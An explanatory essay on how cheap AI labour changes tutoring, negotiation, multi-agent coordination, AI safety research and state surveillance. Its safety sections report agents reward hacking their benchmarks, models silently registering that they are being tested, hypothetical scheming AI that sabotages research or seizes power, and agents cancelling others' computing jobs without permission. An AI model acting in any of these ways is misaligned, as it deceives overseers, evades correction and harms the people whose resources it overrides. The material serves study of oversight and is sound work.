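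If the numbers are urgency scores for a clinic's patients, the final specification is still incomplete, because it doesn't determine who goes first when two patients have the same score. An agent can point this out, but the clinic has to decide whether to see those patients in order of arrival, by age, or by some other rule.

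## What changes when every person and every possible deal gets individual attention?

A good tutor can find the exact step a struggling student has misunderstood. Tutoring programmes raise test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 62nd percentile. But schools mostly teach struggling students in groups, because intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student per year (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*).

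Many other services are standardised for the same reason. A phone company, for example, offers every customer the same contract. If judging one case takes a professional half an hour at $50 an hour, a separate decision has to be worth at least $25 more than following the general rule. If a machine can judge the case for ten cents, much smaller improvements become worthwhile.

### Advice for one person in an epidemic

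Most contact-tracing apps in the Covid-19 pandemic used a single rule: when someone tests positive, all their recent contacts should quarantine. The rule quarantines many healthy people and misses many infectious ones. People are often most infectious before they have symptoms, test results take a day or two, and the 20% to 30% of infected people who have no symptoms may never take a test.

*Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing* (Bengio, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of an app that advises each person separately. The phone stores its owner's age, sex, medical conditions and habits such as smoking, if the owner chooses to enter them. Each day it adds any symptoms and test results. It also records every encounter of at least 15 minutes within two metres, with a risk level that the other person's phone sends.

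Every six hours, a small neural network on the phone estimates how infectious its owner was on each of the last 14 days. Today's estimate determines the advice the owner gets, from no restrictions to full quarantine. The earlier estimates go to the phones of people the owner met on those days. Suppose Ana has lunch with Ben on Wednesday and develops a fever on Friday. Her phone raises its estimate for Wednesday and sends Ben's phone a new risk level, so Ben can avoid a party that weekend even though he feels fine. Under the quarantine rule, he would have received no warning until Ana tested positive.

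To protect privacy, the phones send only 16 different risk levels, and no central authority holds a record of who met whom. Bengio and colleagues worried about both governments and people who might harass an infected neighbour. This protection makes the advice less accurate, because a phone can't reliably determine whether ten warnings come from ten people or from one housemate met ten times, and ten people are the greater danger. The protection is also incomplete. If Ben met only Ana on Wednesday, he knows who the warning is about.

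Adoption is a harder limit, because the app records an encounter only if both people use it. If people mix at random, an app that 20% of them use covers 4% of encounters, and one that 60% use covers 36%. A government could install the app by default and let people opt out, but that makes the privacy question more serious. In an analysis that Stanford HAI describes, the scholars Mello and Wang would accept digital surveillance only if it is the least restrictive way to reach the public health goal.

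The evidence that heavier processing can greatly improve advice comes from simulations. In one, Bengio and colleagues' method slowed the disease more than the quarantine rule did, while people had as many contacts on average. In another simulation, of a city of 100,000 people, a method borrowed from weather forecasting found up to twice as many possible exposures as ordinary tracing did with the same data, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

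Bengio and colleagues designed their network to run on old phones, so it already needed little computing power in 2020. A language model could now ask Ben whether the lunch was outdoors or whether he lives with a frail grandparent, and adjust his advice. That would help people who already use the app, but the app would still miss the same encounters.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Tutoring is a better test of individual attention, because researchers have tried it on thousands of real students. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave very different results.

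| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in 48 classrooms | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379, with 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| Access to the AI | Part of half of all maths lessons | One click away during practice | Optional, on the course website |
| Use | 69% had at least 12 hours | The median pupil used it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | About 15% ever used it |
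| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goals of each lesson and wrote the opening questions. Students then worked in pairs with Google's Gemini, and the teacher led a discussion of what they had learned. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that students were rarely just looking for answers. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the exams. The gain in exam scores would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, although the margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Students who were already good at maths gained most.

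The Tennessee students practised on Khan Academy, a maths website, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo that asked guiding questions instead of giving answers. Most students hardly talked to it. Only 14.5% of student messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the others were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the students' gains match those from Khan Academy without AI.

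The programme cost about $15 per student per year. A gain of 0.07 SD for $15 is nearly 50 times as large per dollar as a gain of 0.3 SD for $3,000. But a school can't multiply one student's gain by buying more copies of the software, so a student who needs the larger improvement may still need a human tutor.

The Maryland result is the least convincing of the three. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) found lower grades and much less participation in quizzes, assignments and online discussions among students with access to the tutor. Bartanen, an education professor, objects in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that hardly anyone used the assistant. About 40% of the students who did used it in only one session. By the end of the term, only two instructors had it set to guide students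 instead of giving them answers.

A quick calculation supports the objection. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 SD. If only the 15% who used the assistant were harmed, they would have lost 1.9 SD on average, enough to take a typical student into the bottom 3% of the class. A loss that large is hard to believe when many of them opened the tool only once. The instructors may have taught differently because the assistant was available, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders could change the estimate a lot.

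The best explanation for the different results is probably that only some teachers made the AI part of the lesson. Setting aside time for practice isn't enough, since students in Tennessee had a daily session and still ignored the tutor. Encouragement doesn't increase use much either. In a Stanford study covered by Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), students spent only one to four more minutes a week with an AI literacy tutor when human tutors offered motivation and support.

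Sierra Leone also has a shortage of qualified teachers, so an AI tutor may have had more to add there. But a fourth trial found gains of similar size at universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools made by instructors who volunteered to design them for their own courses. Some built role-playing exercises and others practice tutors, and most required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Average scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 SD per class. The volunteers may have been unusually keen, so a university that required all its instructors to take part might see smaller gains.

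AI has made individual explanations affordable, but students still have to engage with them, and that seems to be a bigger problem than the quality of the tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors on material for the GRE, an exam for applicants to American graduate schools, but every student in that study actually worked with a tutor.

### Searching a million possible deals

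Negotiators often settle one issue at a time, because considering every combination would take too long. This can waste good trades. Suppose a landlord and a shopkeeper disagree about the length of a lease and about who pays for repairs. Each gives points to the outcomes they want:

| Package | Landlord | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, landlord pays for repairs | 6 | 7 |
| Five years, shopkeeper pays | 9 | 0 |
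| One year, landlord pays | 0 | 9 |
| One year, shopkeeper pays | 3 | 2 |

If they compromise by letting each side win one issue, they could end up with the last package, although both prefer the top one. The top package is Pareto efficient, which means that any package better for one side would be worse for the other side.

With two issues, anyone can see this. With ten issues and four options for each, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, packages. Here is how agents could search them all:

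1. Each party's agent asks its client what matters and gives points to each of the 40 options.
2. A program adds up the points of every package for every party.
3. It removes any package that some party likes less than having no deal.
4. It removes any package if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
5. The agents explain a few of the remaining packages to their clients, who choose or go on bargaining.

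Step 4 has about 550 billion pairs of packages to compare, but with only two parties the program doesn't have to compare them all. It sorts the packages from best to worst for the landlord, breaking ties in the shopkeeper's favour, and goes down the list. It keeps a package only if the shopkeeper likes it better than every package above it.

Adding up points assumes that the issues don't affect each other, but they often do. A landlord may care more about a long lease if the tenant pays for repairs. Scoring every pair of options on different issues would take another 720 numbers from each party. Alternatively, a small model could read a description of every package and judge it as a whole. At a fiftieth of a cent per package, that would cost about $210 for each party.

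Forethought also wants agents to examine what different coalitions would think of each deal, since a group that could do better by itself may walk out. Twenty parties can form over a million coalitions, so having a model judge every package for every coalition would take 1.1 trillion judgements and cost about $220 million. In practice, agents would have to discard most packages before consulting a model.

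The search can't determine who should benefit, since the packages that give one side nine points and the other nothing remain after step 4 too. The search also depends on agents knowing what their clients want, which clients themselves may not know until they see a concrete offer.

### Experiments with mediators and markets

Part of this process already works in simple settings. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, helped small groups discuss divisive political questions. Each member wrote an opinion. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. It then revised that statement in response to members' criticisms. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.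 That lead is modest, but the system could serve thousands of small groups much more easily than human mediators could. However, the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, unlike people who are dividing money.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how a system for real negotiations might work. Each party would have an AI delegate, and the delegates would talk through a neutral mediator. The mediator would use everyone's private information to look for a deal they would all like, without revealing any of it. Forethought suggests starting with low-stakes questions, such as the temperature of an office, because current systems aren't secure enough for important negotiations.

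For the 2025 MIT AI Negotiation Competition, people from over 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other in thousands of rounds. According to Harvard's Program on Negotiation, the organisers scored the share each agent won, the joint benefit, and how satisfied the other side was. Measuring these separately makes sense because an agent can win a large share of a deal that has little joint benefit.

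In another 2025 experiment, Microsoft's simulated *Magentic Marketplace*, customers' agents bought from sellers' agents. The customers' agents strongly tended to take the first offer, even though the ability to compare every offer is part of why people use agents. As a result, replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

### Agreements too small to negotiate today

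The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could resolve many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a builder plans to start drilling at seven in the morning. A neighbour would pay $20 for a nine o'clock start, which would cost the builder only $8, so a deal would create $12 of value. But if each spends half an hour negotiating and values their time at $30 an hour, the talks cost $30, so they don't bother. If two AI agents can settle it for 50 cents, the deal is worthwhile, and so are many others about parking, deliveries and shared equipment.

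Making bargaining easier doesn't make people honest, though. The builder may claim that the delay costs $18, and the neighbour may claim that it is worth only $15. Then there is no deal, although both would have gained from one. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary bargaining procedure can generally avoid this problem without an outside subsidy. Suppose a buyer and a seller each have a private value for an item, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Even under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer values it at least $25 more than the seller does. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the deals with the smallest gains and account for only 16% of the total possible gains.

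More computing power doesn't change that result, because the missing information is private. A mediator that could inspect the builder's real costs and keep them confidential might reduce the problem. Forethought aims more modestly to make lying rarely worthwhile or hard to do well.

Enforcement can also cost more than the deal is worth. If one in 50 drilling agreements ends in a dispute that costs $1,000 to resolve, disputes cost an average of $20 per agreement, more than the $12 gain. At $50 per dispute, the average is $1. Forethought proposes cheap AI arbitration with an appeal to humans, but doubts that today's systems can weigh conflicting evidence well enough in high-stakes disputes. Courts would also have to recognise the AI's decisions.

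Deals could favor the side with the better agent. A company that has bargained with a million customers can learn how much each kind of customer will concede, while a customer's agent may have little information beyond one person's wishes. Both sides may still gain, but the company could get most of the benefit. Easier coordination would also help price-fixers and other harmful groups.

### When everyone has their own agent

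Even honest agents with similar abilities can hinder each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where several people shared something scarce. It compared a coordinator, which served everyone, with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could talk to each other. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a share of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, it instead shows the share of urgent patients booked in time while also rebooking the patient who lost the slot.

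| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. One person made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams did.

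The failures had different causes. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and this got worse as teams grew. Among teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with sixteen. With the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it often completed the order before the message arrived. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs.

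A better group result can hide unfair treatment. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference, but a person whose job was cancelled or shrunk might reasonably prefer a less efficient team.

Fairly simple changes helped, but each worked only for a particular problem. At the clinic, telling every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and book before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, higher than the coordinator's. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group-booking episodes. With a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when the agents simply tried again. Putting one agent in charge of the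 order made almost no difference for group bookings, although a team leader helped a lot with the computing budget.

Sometimes giving agents a reason to behave differently from each other is enough to improve their results. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 tasks. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12. The numbers made no difference with another model, Haiku.

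A coordinator avoids many of these problems because it sees every request, but people have to trust it with their information and accept that it isn't on anyone's side. That may be easy for colleagues who share a budget, but it is much harder for a landlord and a tenant, or for two companies. There may also be nobody with the authority to appoint a coordinator or make every agent read its messages.

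## Which approaches to making AI safe depend on large amounts of AI labour?

AI safety research has more promising ideas than people to test them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, point out that time spent on well-defined problems leaves researchers less time for vaguer ones that need human judgement more. AI agents could supply the missing labour. Forethought thinks this might turn alignment from a problem people can't solve in time into a matter of "devoting enough compute to it". But the same agents can do the research that makes AI more powerful, which leaves less time to make it safe.

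### Two feedback loops

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI does AI research and produces more capable AI, which does the research faster. In the other, people use AI they can safely work with to learn how to handle the next, more capable generation. Carlsmith expects disaster if the first loop accelerates while the second still depends on slow, scarce human labour, unless safety turns out to need little work or developers hold back.

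Amdahl's law shows how the second loop could fall behind. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months of human research to build and another 12 to make safe. Machines take over 95% of the first job and 75% of the second, and do that work instantly. The new generation is then ready in 18 days, but making it safe takes three months. Safety can keep up only if machines take over about as large a share of the safety work as of the capability work, or if developers wait.

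Carlsmith recommends aiming first for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything), because anyone who could do that could also build the safe alignment researcher. Developers could then run many copies of this researcher to help with the harder job, and people could still check its work.

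### The period when AI speeds up its own development

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed what she calls "crunch time" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. It begins when AI has automated all or nearly all of the AI research at a leading company. Progress that would otherwise take ten years or more might then take a year or two, or even six months. (OpenAI's agents, which still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers give them, are well short of this.)

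Cotra wants companies to move as much of that labour as possible from AI research to protection:

- **Alignment:** keeping the AI systems that do the work, and the systems they help to build, honest and steerable.
- **Computer security:** finding and patching flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers can use them.
- **Biodefence:** detecting new pathogens, developing treatments and producing protective equipment much faster.
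- **Collective decisions:** helping people find the truth, and finding compromises on questions such as who gets the resources of space.

The plan needs a period when AI can help a lot but is not yet uncontrollable. Cotra thinks this period has to last at least six months or so without any drastic slowdown, and people have to notice when it starts. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days, nobody would have time to redirect AI labour to safety work.

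AI could also develop abilities in the wrong order. Current models help Cotra's friends in machine learning far more than they help her with grant decisions. Much of safety research resembles machine learning, so it should benefit early, but AI may not help with negotiation and moral philosophy until later. She thinks AI that excels at AI research could partly solve this by training other systems in the skills they lack.

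### Consultants who consult consultants

Some safety proposals assumed from the start that there would be more thinking than people could supply. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary arrangement called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person who gets a hard question can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can consult copies of their own, so nobody has to understand more than a small part of the question.

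If everyone asks ten further questions, each to a different person, a tree with five levels below the first person needs 111,111 people. At an hour each and $50 an hour, one answer costs $5.6 million. If a machine can do each person's part for a cent, the answer costs $1,111.

Christiano proposed building something similar by training a model to imitate a person who has the model's help. The person then works with the improved model, the next version learns to imitate the two working together, and the process repeats. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei used this method to teach models five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, without supplying the answers to the full problems.

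OpenAI tried a related method on books in 2021. Its model could cover a whole book by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, but the results were usually worse than a person's summary. People who had read the books gave 5% of the model's summaries six points out of seven, which was about the average score for human summaries.

Large trees also need very reliable answers. If each answer has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong, a tree of 111,111 answers contains at least one mistake about two-thirds of the time.

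Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, could make such a tree much easier to check. Two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge. The honest one points to a false claim, then to the false part of that claim, and after five such choices the judge has one small question to settle instead of a whole tree to check. In their toy test, a judge program had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels that two debaters picked.

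Tests of debate with language models gave mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. When the debaters' only advantage was being more capable, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Supervising a more capable AI is often closer to this second situation.

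Beth Barnes and Christiano had found a deeper problem by 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show where the argument fails. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version of debate in which one debater breaks up a claim and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that the honest debater can win without finding the exact mistake, but only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those estimates.

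Researchers now call such methods "scalable oversight", which means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far this can go. He finds it hard to believe that these methods would let ordinary online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory.

### Choosing each change to a model

Forethought's idea for using AI labour inside training is to assess possible changes to a model's weights before making them. It gives no procedure, but one could look like this:

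1. Calculate eight possible updates, each from a different batch of training examples.
2. Apply each update to a separate copy of the model.
3. Give every copy the same test conversations, and compare its internal activity with the original's.
4. Have an AI assessor read the results and score each copy for both ability and alignment.
5. Keep the best update, or none if all of them look harmful.
6. Repeat until training ends.

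Even a brief assessment takes much more computing than ordinary training. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it. If a batch has a million tokens, calculating eight updates takes as much computing as eight ordinary training steps. Testing each of the eight updated copies with a million tokens of conversation adds the equivalent of 2.7 steps, and having an equally large model read the results adds another 2.7. The total is about 13 times the computing for an ordinary step.

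A thorough investigation costs far more. Wen and colleagues spent about $22 an hour on each of their research agents, including the computing for experiments. If an agent takes an hour to assess one candidate, a short training run of 1,000 updates costs:

| When agents choose among eight candidates | Assessments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At every update | 8,000 | $176,000 |
| After every 100 updates | 80 | $1,760 |
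| Once, after eight complete runs | 8 | $176 |

Assessing larger steps also produces better evidence. Suppose a model deceives people in 5% of test conversations, and each update adds 0.01 percentage points. A thousand such updates would triple the rate to 15%. Detecting the effect of one update by counting deceptive conversations would take about 38 million conversations with each version of the model, while detecting the total change would take about 70 with each. Comparing the exact probabilities that both versions assign to the same replies would reduce the noise, but the test would still have to elicit the deception.

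Looking inside the model might reveal changes that conversations miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models' neurons (small units of the network that respond to certain patterns) before and after extra training. This helped an auditor find behaviour that the training was designed to hide. They also tested methods of "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of these methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead, so an assessor that only asked questions could easily have approved a change that hadn't worked.

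The assessor's mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary test, because developers use its scores to choose the model's updates. If the assessor scores eight candidates perfectly, the one it ranks highest is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the scores and the true effects is only 0.1, the gain falls to 0.14. If the assessor overlooks some kind of deception, updates that produce it can pass a thousand times in a row. Developers would therefore need other tests that play no part in choosing the updates.

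For now, choosing among complete training runs looks like the more practical version. AI agents have already used it to reduce several kinds of bad behaviour.

### Agents that run the experiments

Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A strong model, the student, has to learn which of two chat replies people prefer. It learns only from the judgements of a weaker model, the teacher, which is often wrong. A method is scored by how much of the gap between the two models it closes. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

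Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They did better when each began with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon settled on the same few.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another of the agents' methods failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set up this test poorly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of particular models and data.

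The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, a behaviour called reward hacking. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. The researchers had tried hard to remove such shortcuts.

In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each of ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and leaking private information. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper on its proposed method and trained a small model for about half an hour. Another copy of Claude checked the code for cheating before a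 separate program scored the result.

Several features of the design made shortcuts harder. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero instead of the 40% an ordinary average would give. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. It also hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top method for each of the ten failures improved results on that benchmark. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise.

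For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than it seems. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. In a more informative comparison, agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction.

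The agents in this study cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computing for training, while the people were paid $150. But the saving depends on how many hours each needs. At $150 an hour, the two people in the first study would have cost $16,800 for seven eight-hour days, slightly less than the agents, which got a much better score.

### Audits and reading a model's internal activity

An audit can look for failures that nobody has thought to write a benchmark for. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, uses one model to act out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and another to grade the transcripts. Its first release, in October 2025, included results for 14 models on 111 starting scenarios. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents' best methods also reduced bad behaviour in Petri's conversations for almost every failure.

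More AI labour can make audits better. In July 2025 Anthropic tested an investigator agent on a model with a planted flaw. A single investigation found the flaw's cause 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

AI can also read what models have written. For a 2025 study of the values Claude expresses, Anthropic used AI to go through 700,000 conversations. In a few small groups of conversations, Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality, probably because users had got around its safeguards. A sample could easily have missed these groups.

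A model's transcripts are less informative when it does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. The Anthropic team's main aim used to be a full understanding of neural networks, which meant dividing them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

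According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has proved tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how this can work. One copy of a model turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry useful information.

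In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass an ordinary audit. Agents with these descriptions also investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents with other tools.

However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

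Describing all of a model's activity would take an enormous amount of text, so it helps to have a quicker way to decide where to look. A probe is a small program trained to recognise one pattern in a model's internal numbers. The model produces those numbers anyway, so checking them takes little extra computation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking as it happens. Auditors could use probes to scan everything and generate written descriptions only for flagged sessions, although they would miss problems that no probe was trained to recognise.

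### Can anyone tell good safety research from plausible research?

Both agent studies relied on scores, but much of safety research has none. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of such research "enormously challenging". Chen and colleagues later gave the paper a more cautious title, dropping "reliably" and limiting the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

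Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge them. Some work can be judged simply by whether it improves a number. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematical proofs provide good evidence. People judge conceptual research, such as an argument about how a superintelligence would behave, mostly by thinking it over, which has rarely led to agreement in philosophy and futurism.

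Cotra expects AI to be better at work that gives quick, clear feedback. If people train a model by approving proposals that look good, it will learn to write proposals that look good, whether or not they would work.

In reply, Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, agents could run thousands of tests of debate on questions with known answers. This would be a good use of plentiful AI labour, though success on questions people can check is only indirect evidence of how well debate works on questions they can't.

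*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* suggests training AI advisers only on data through 2020, then testing whether they can forecast later events and make the major discoveries of later years. If they passed, a "parliament" of them could do the equivalent of many months of research and debate on a question such as whether to release a model. The developer would follow its advice if it was likely to be better than what people would have concluded themselves.

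History can supply many such tests, but none of them involves an AI more capable than people. An adviser with excellent forecasts for 2023 could still be wrong about such an AI, and developers might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

### Can people trust the AI that does the work?

An AI with goals of its own might sabotage the research or deliberately do less than it could. Carlsmith calls this scheming. Scheming makes good evaluation more important, because a schemer would put mistakes where nobody is likely to look, whereas an honest researcher's mistakes are partly random. Evaluation alone isn't enough, because the AI could also withhold good ideas, and nobody can evaluate ideas they haven't seen.

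Carlsmith sees three possible ways forward. Scheming might not arise in the systems needed for this work, developers might detect and prevent it, or they might get good research even from a system that is scheming. He finds the last option frightening. Agents can help with detection by running audits and testing the tools that read a model's internal activity, but people need independent evidence that those agents are honest.

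Some critics think it is contradictory to ask an untrustworthy AI to solve the problem of untrustworthy AI. Cotra replies that other defensive work carries the same danger, because an AI that wanted to seize power would also have reasons to do a bad job on vaccines or computer security. Checking everything the AI does would slow the work down, but without those checks it would have a chance to take over.

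The best early tasks are therefore probably those where a dishonest worker gains little. A formal proof or a security fix can be useful whoever produced it, as long as people check that it does what they asked for. Relying on a theory of how to make a superintelligence loyal would require much more trust in its author.

### Will companies assign the labour?

Cotra says the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI to do a growing share of the safety work. But a leading company that moved its agents from capability research to safety could lose its lead. She hopes that clear evidence that superintelligence is approaching would make it easier for companies to agree to make this move together, or to pause. They could also commit computing power to safety in advance.

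Outside funders could pay for some of the work. More than 80% of the grant money Cotra dealt with went to salaries, and she thinks that within a few years most of it might be better spent on AI. At Wen and colleagues' rate of $22 per agent-hour, $1 billion would buy about 45 million hours, roughly the number that 22,000 people work in a year. This assumes that the funder can buy the agents it needs, and Cotra warns that a company far ahead of its competitors could keep its best models for itself, leaving outside safety researchers with weaker ones.

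## Which harmful strategies become practical too?

The cost of labour has also protected people. A state could record every phone call, but it couldn't pay enough staff to listen to them all. A fraudster could send the same letter to a million strangers but couldn't research each one first. The threshold formula applies to harmful projects too, so a fall in the price of thinking makes some of them worth attempting.

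### Listening to everyone

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time officers and 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, according to Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like the Stasi* (2026). Even with one officer or informant for every 59 people, the Stasi couldn't watch everybody closely. ProPublica's *How the Stasi spied on social networks* describes the file of a man who wrote poetry against the regime. The Stasi assigned three informants to him, but didn't open his mail or listen to his calls.

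In *AI and Spying*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they call, from spying, which records what they say. Phones and payment cards made surveillance easy years ago, but spying still needed somebody to listen to conversations and make sense of them. AI can do that, and it can also search old recordings to find, for example, everyone who discussed a protest last month.

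Large archives of phone calls already exist. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Israel's Unit 8200 used to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and could store those of millions of Palestinians after it began using Microsoft's cloud. Leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held Israeli military data equivalent to 200 million hours of audio, though it isn't clear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft says it knew of no surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli army denies that Microsoft stored or processed data for it.

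Listening to 200 million hours of speech would take 100,000 people a year of full-time work and cost $3.2 billion at $16 an hour. A transcript of one hour is about 12,000 tokens. AI could read all the transcripts for about $360,000 at the small-model price used earlier for reading a million pages, plus the cost of transcribing the speech.

Video is more expensive. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh estimates that having AI look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost $30 billion a year. He expects this cost to fall tenfold each year, to reach $30 million in three years. At the slower rate that Roodman and Bye measured for older levels of ability, it would fall to about $290 million in that time, which a large government could still easily afford.

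Some records go unread because there are too many. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to McKenzie in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. If each report is five pages long, a small model could read them all for about $4,200.

False alarms hinder police who are trying to prevent an attack, because they have to investigate every innocent person the system flags. False alarms matter much less when police want a pretext for an arrest, because the system doesn't need to be accurate. An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that when the army doesn't have a good enough reason to arrest someone, it finds an excuse in the archive. Other sources said the archive had prevented attacks and saved lives.

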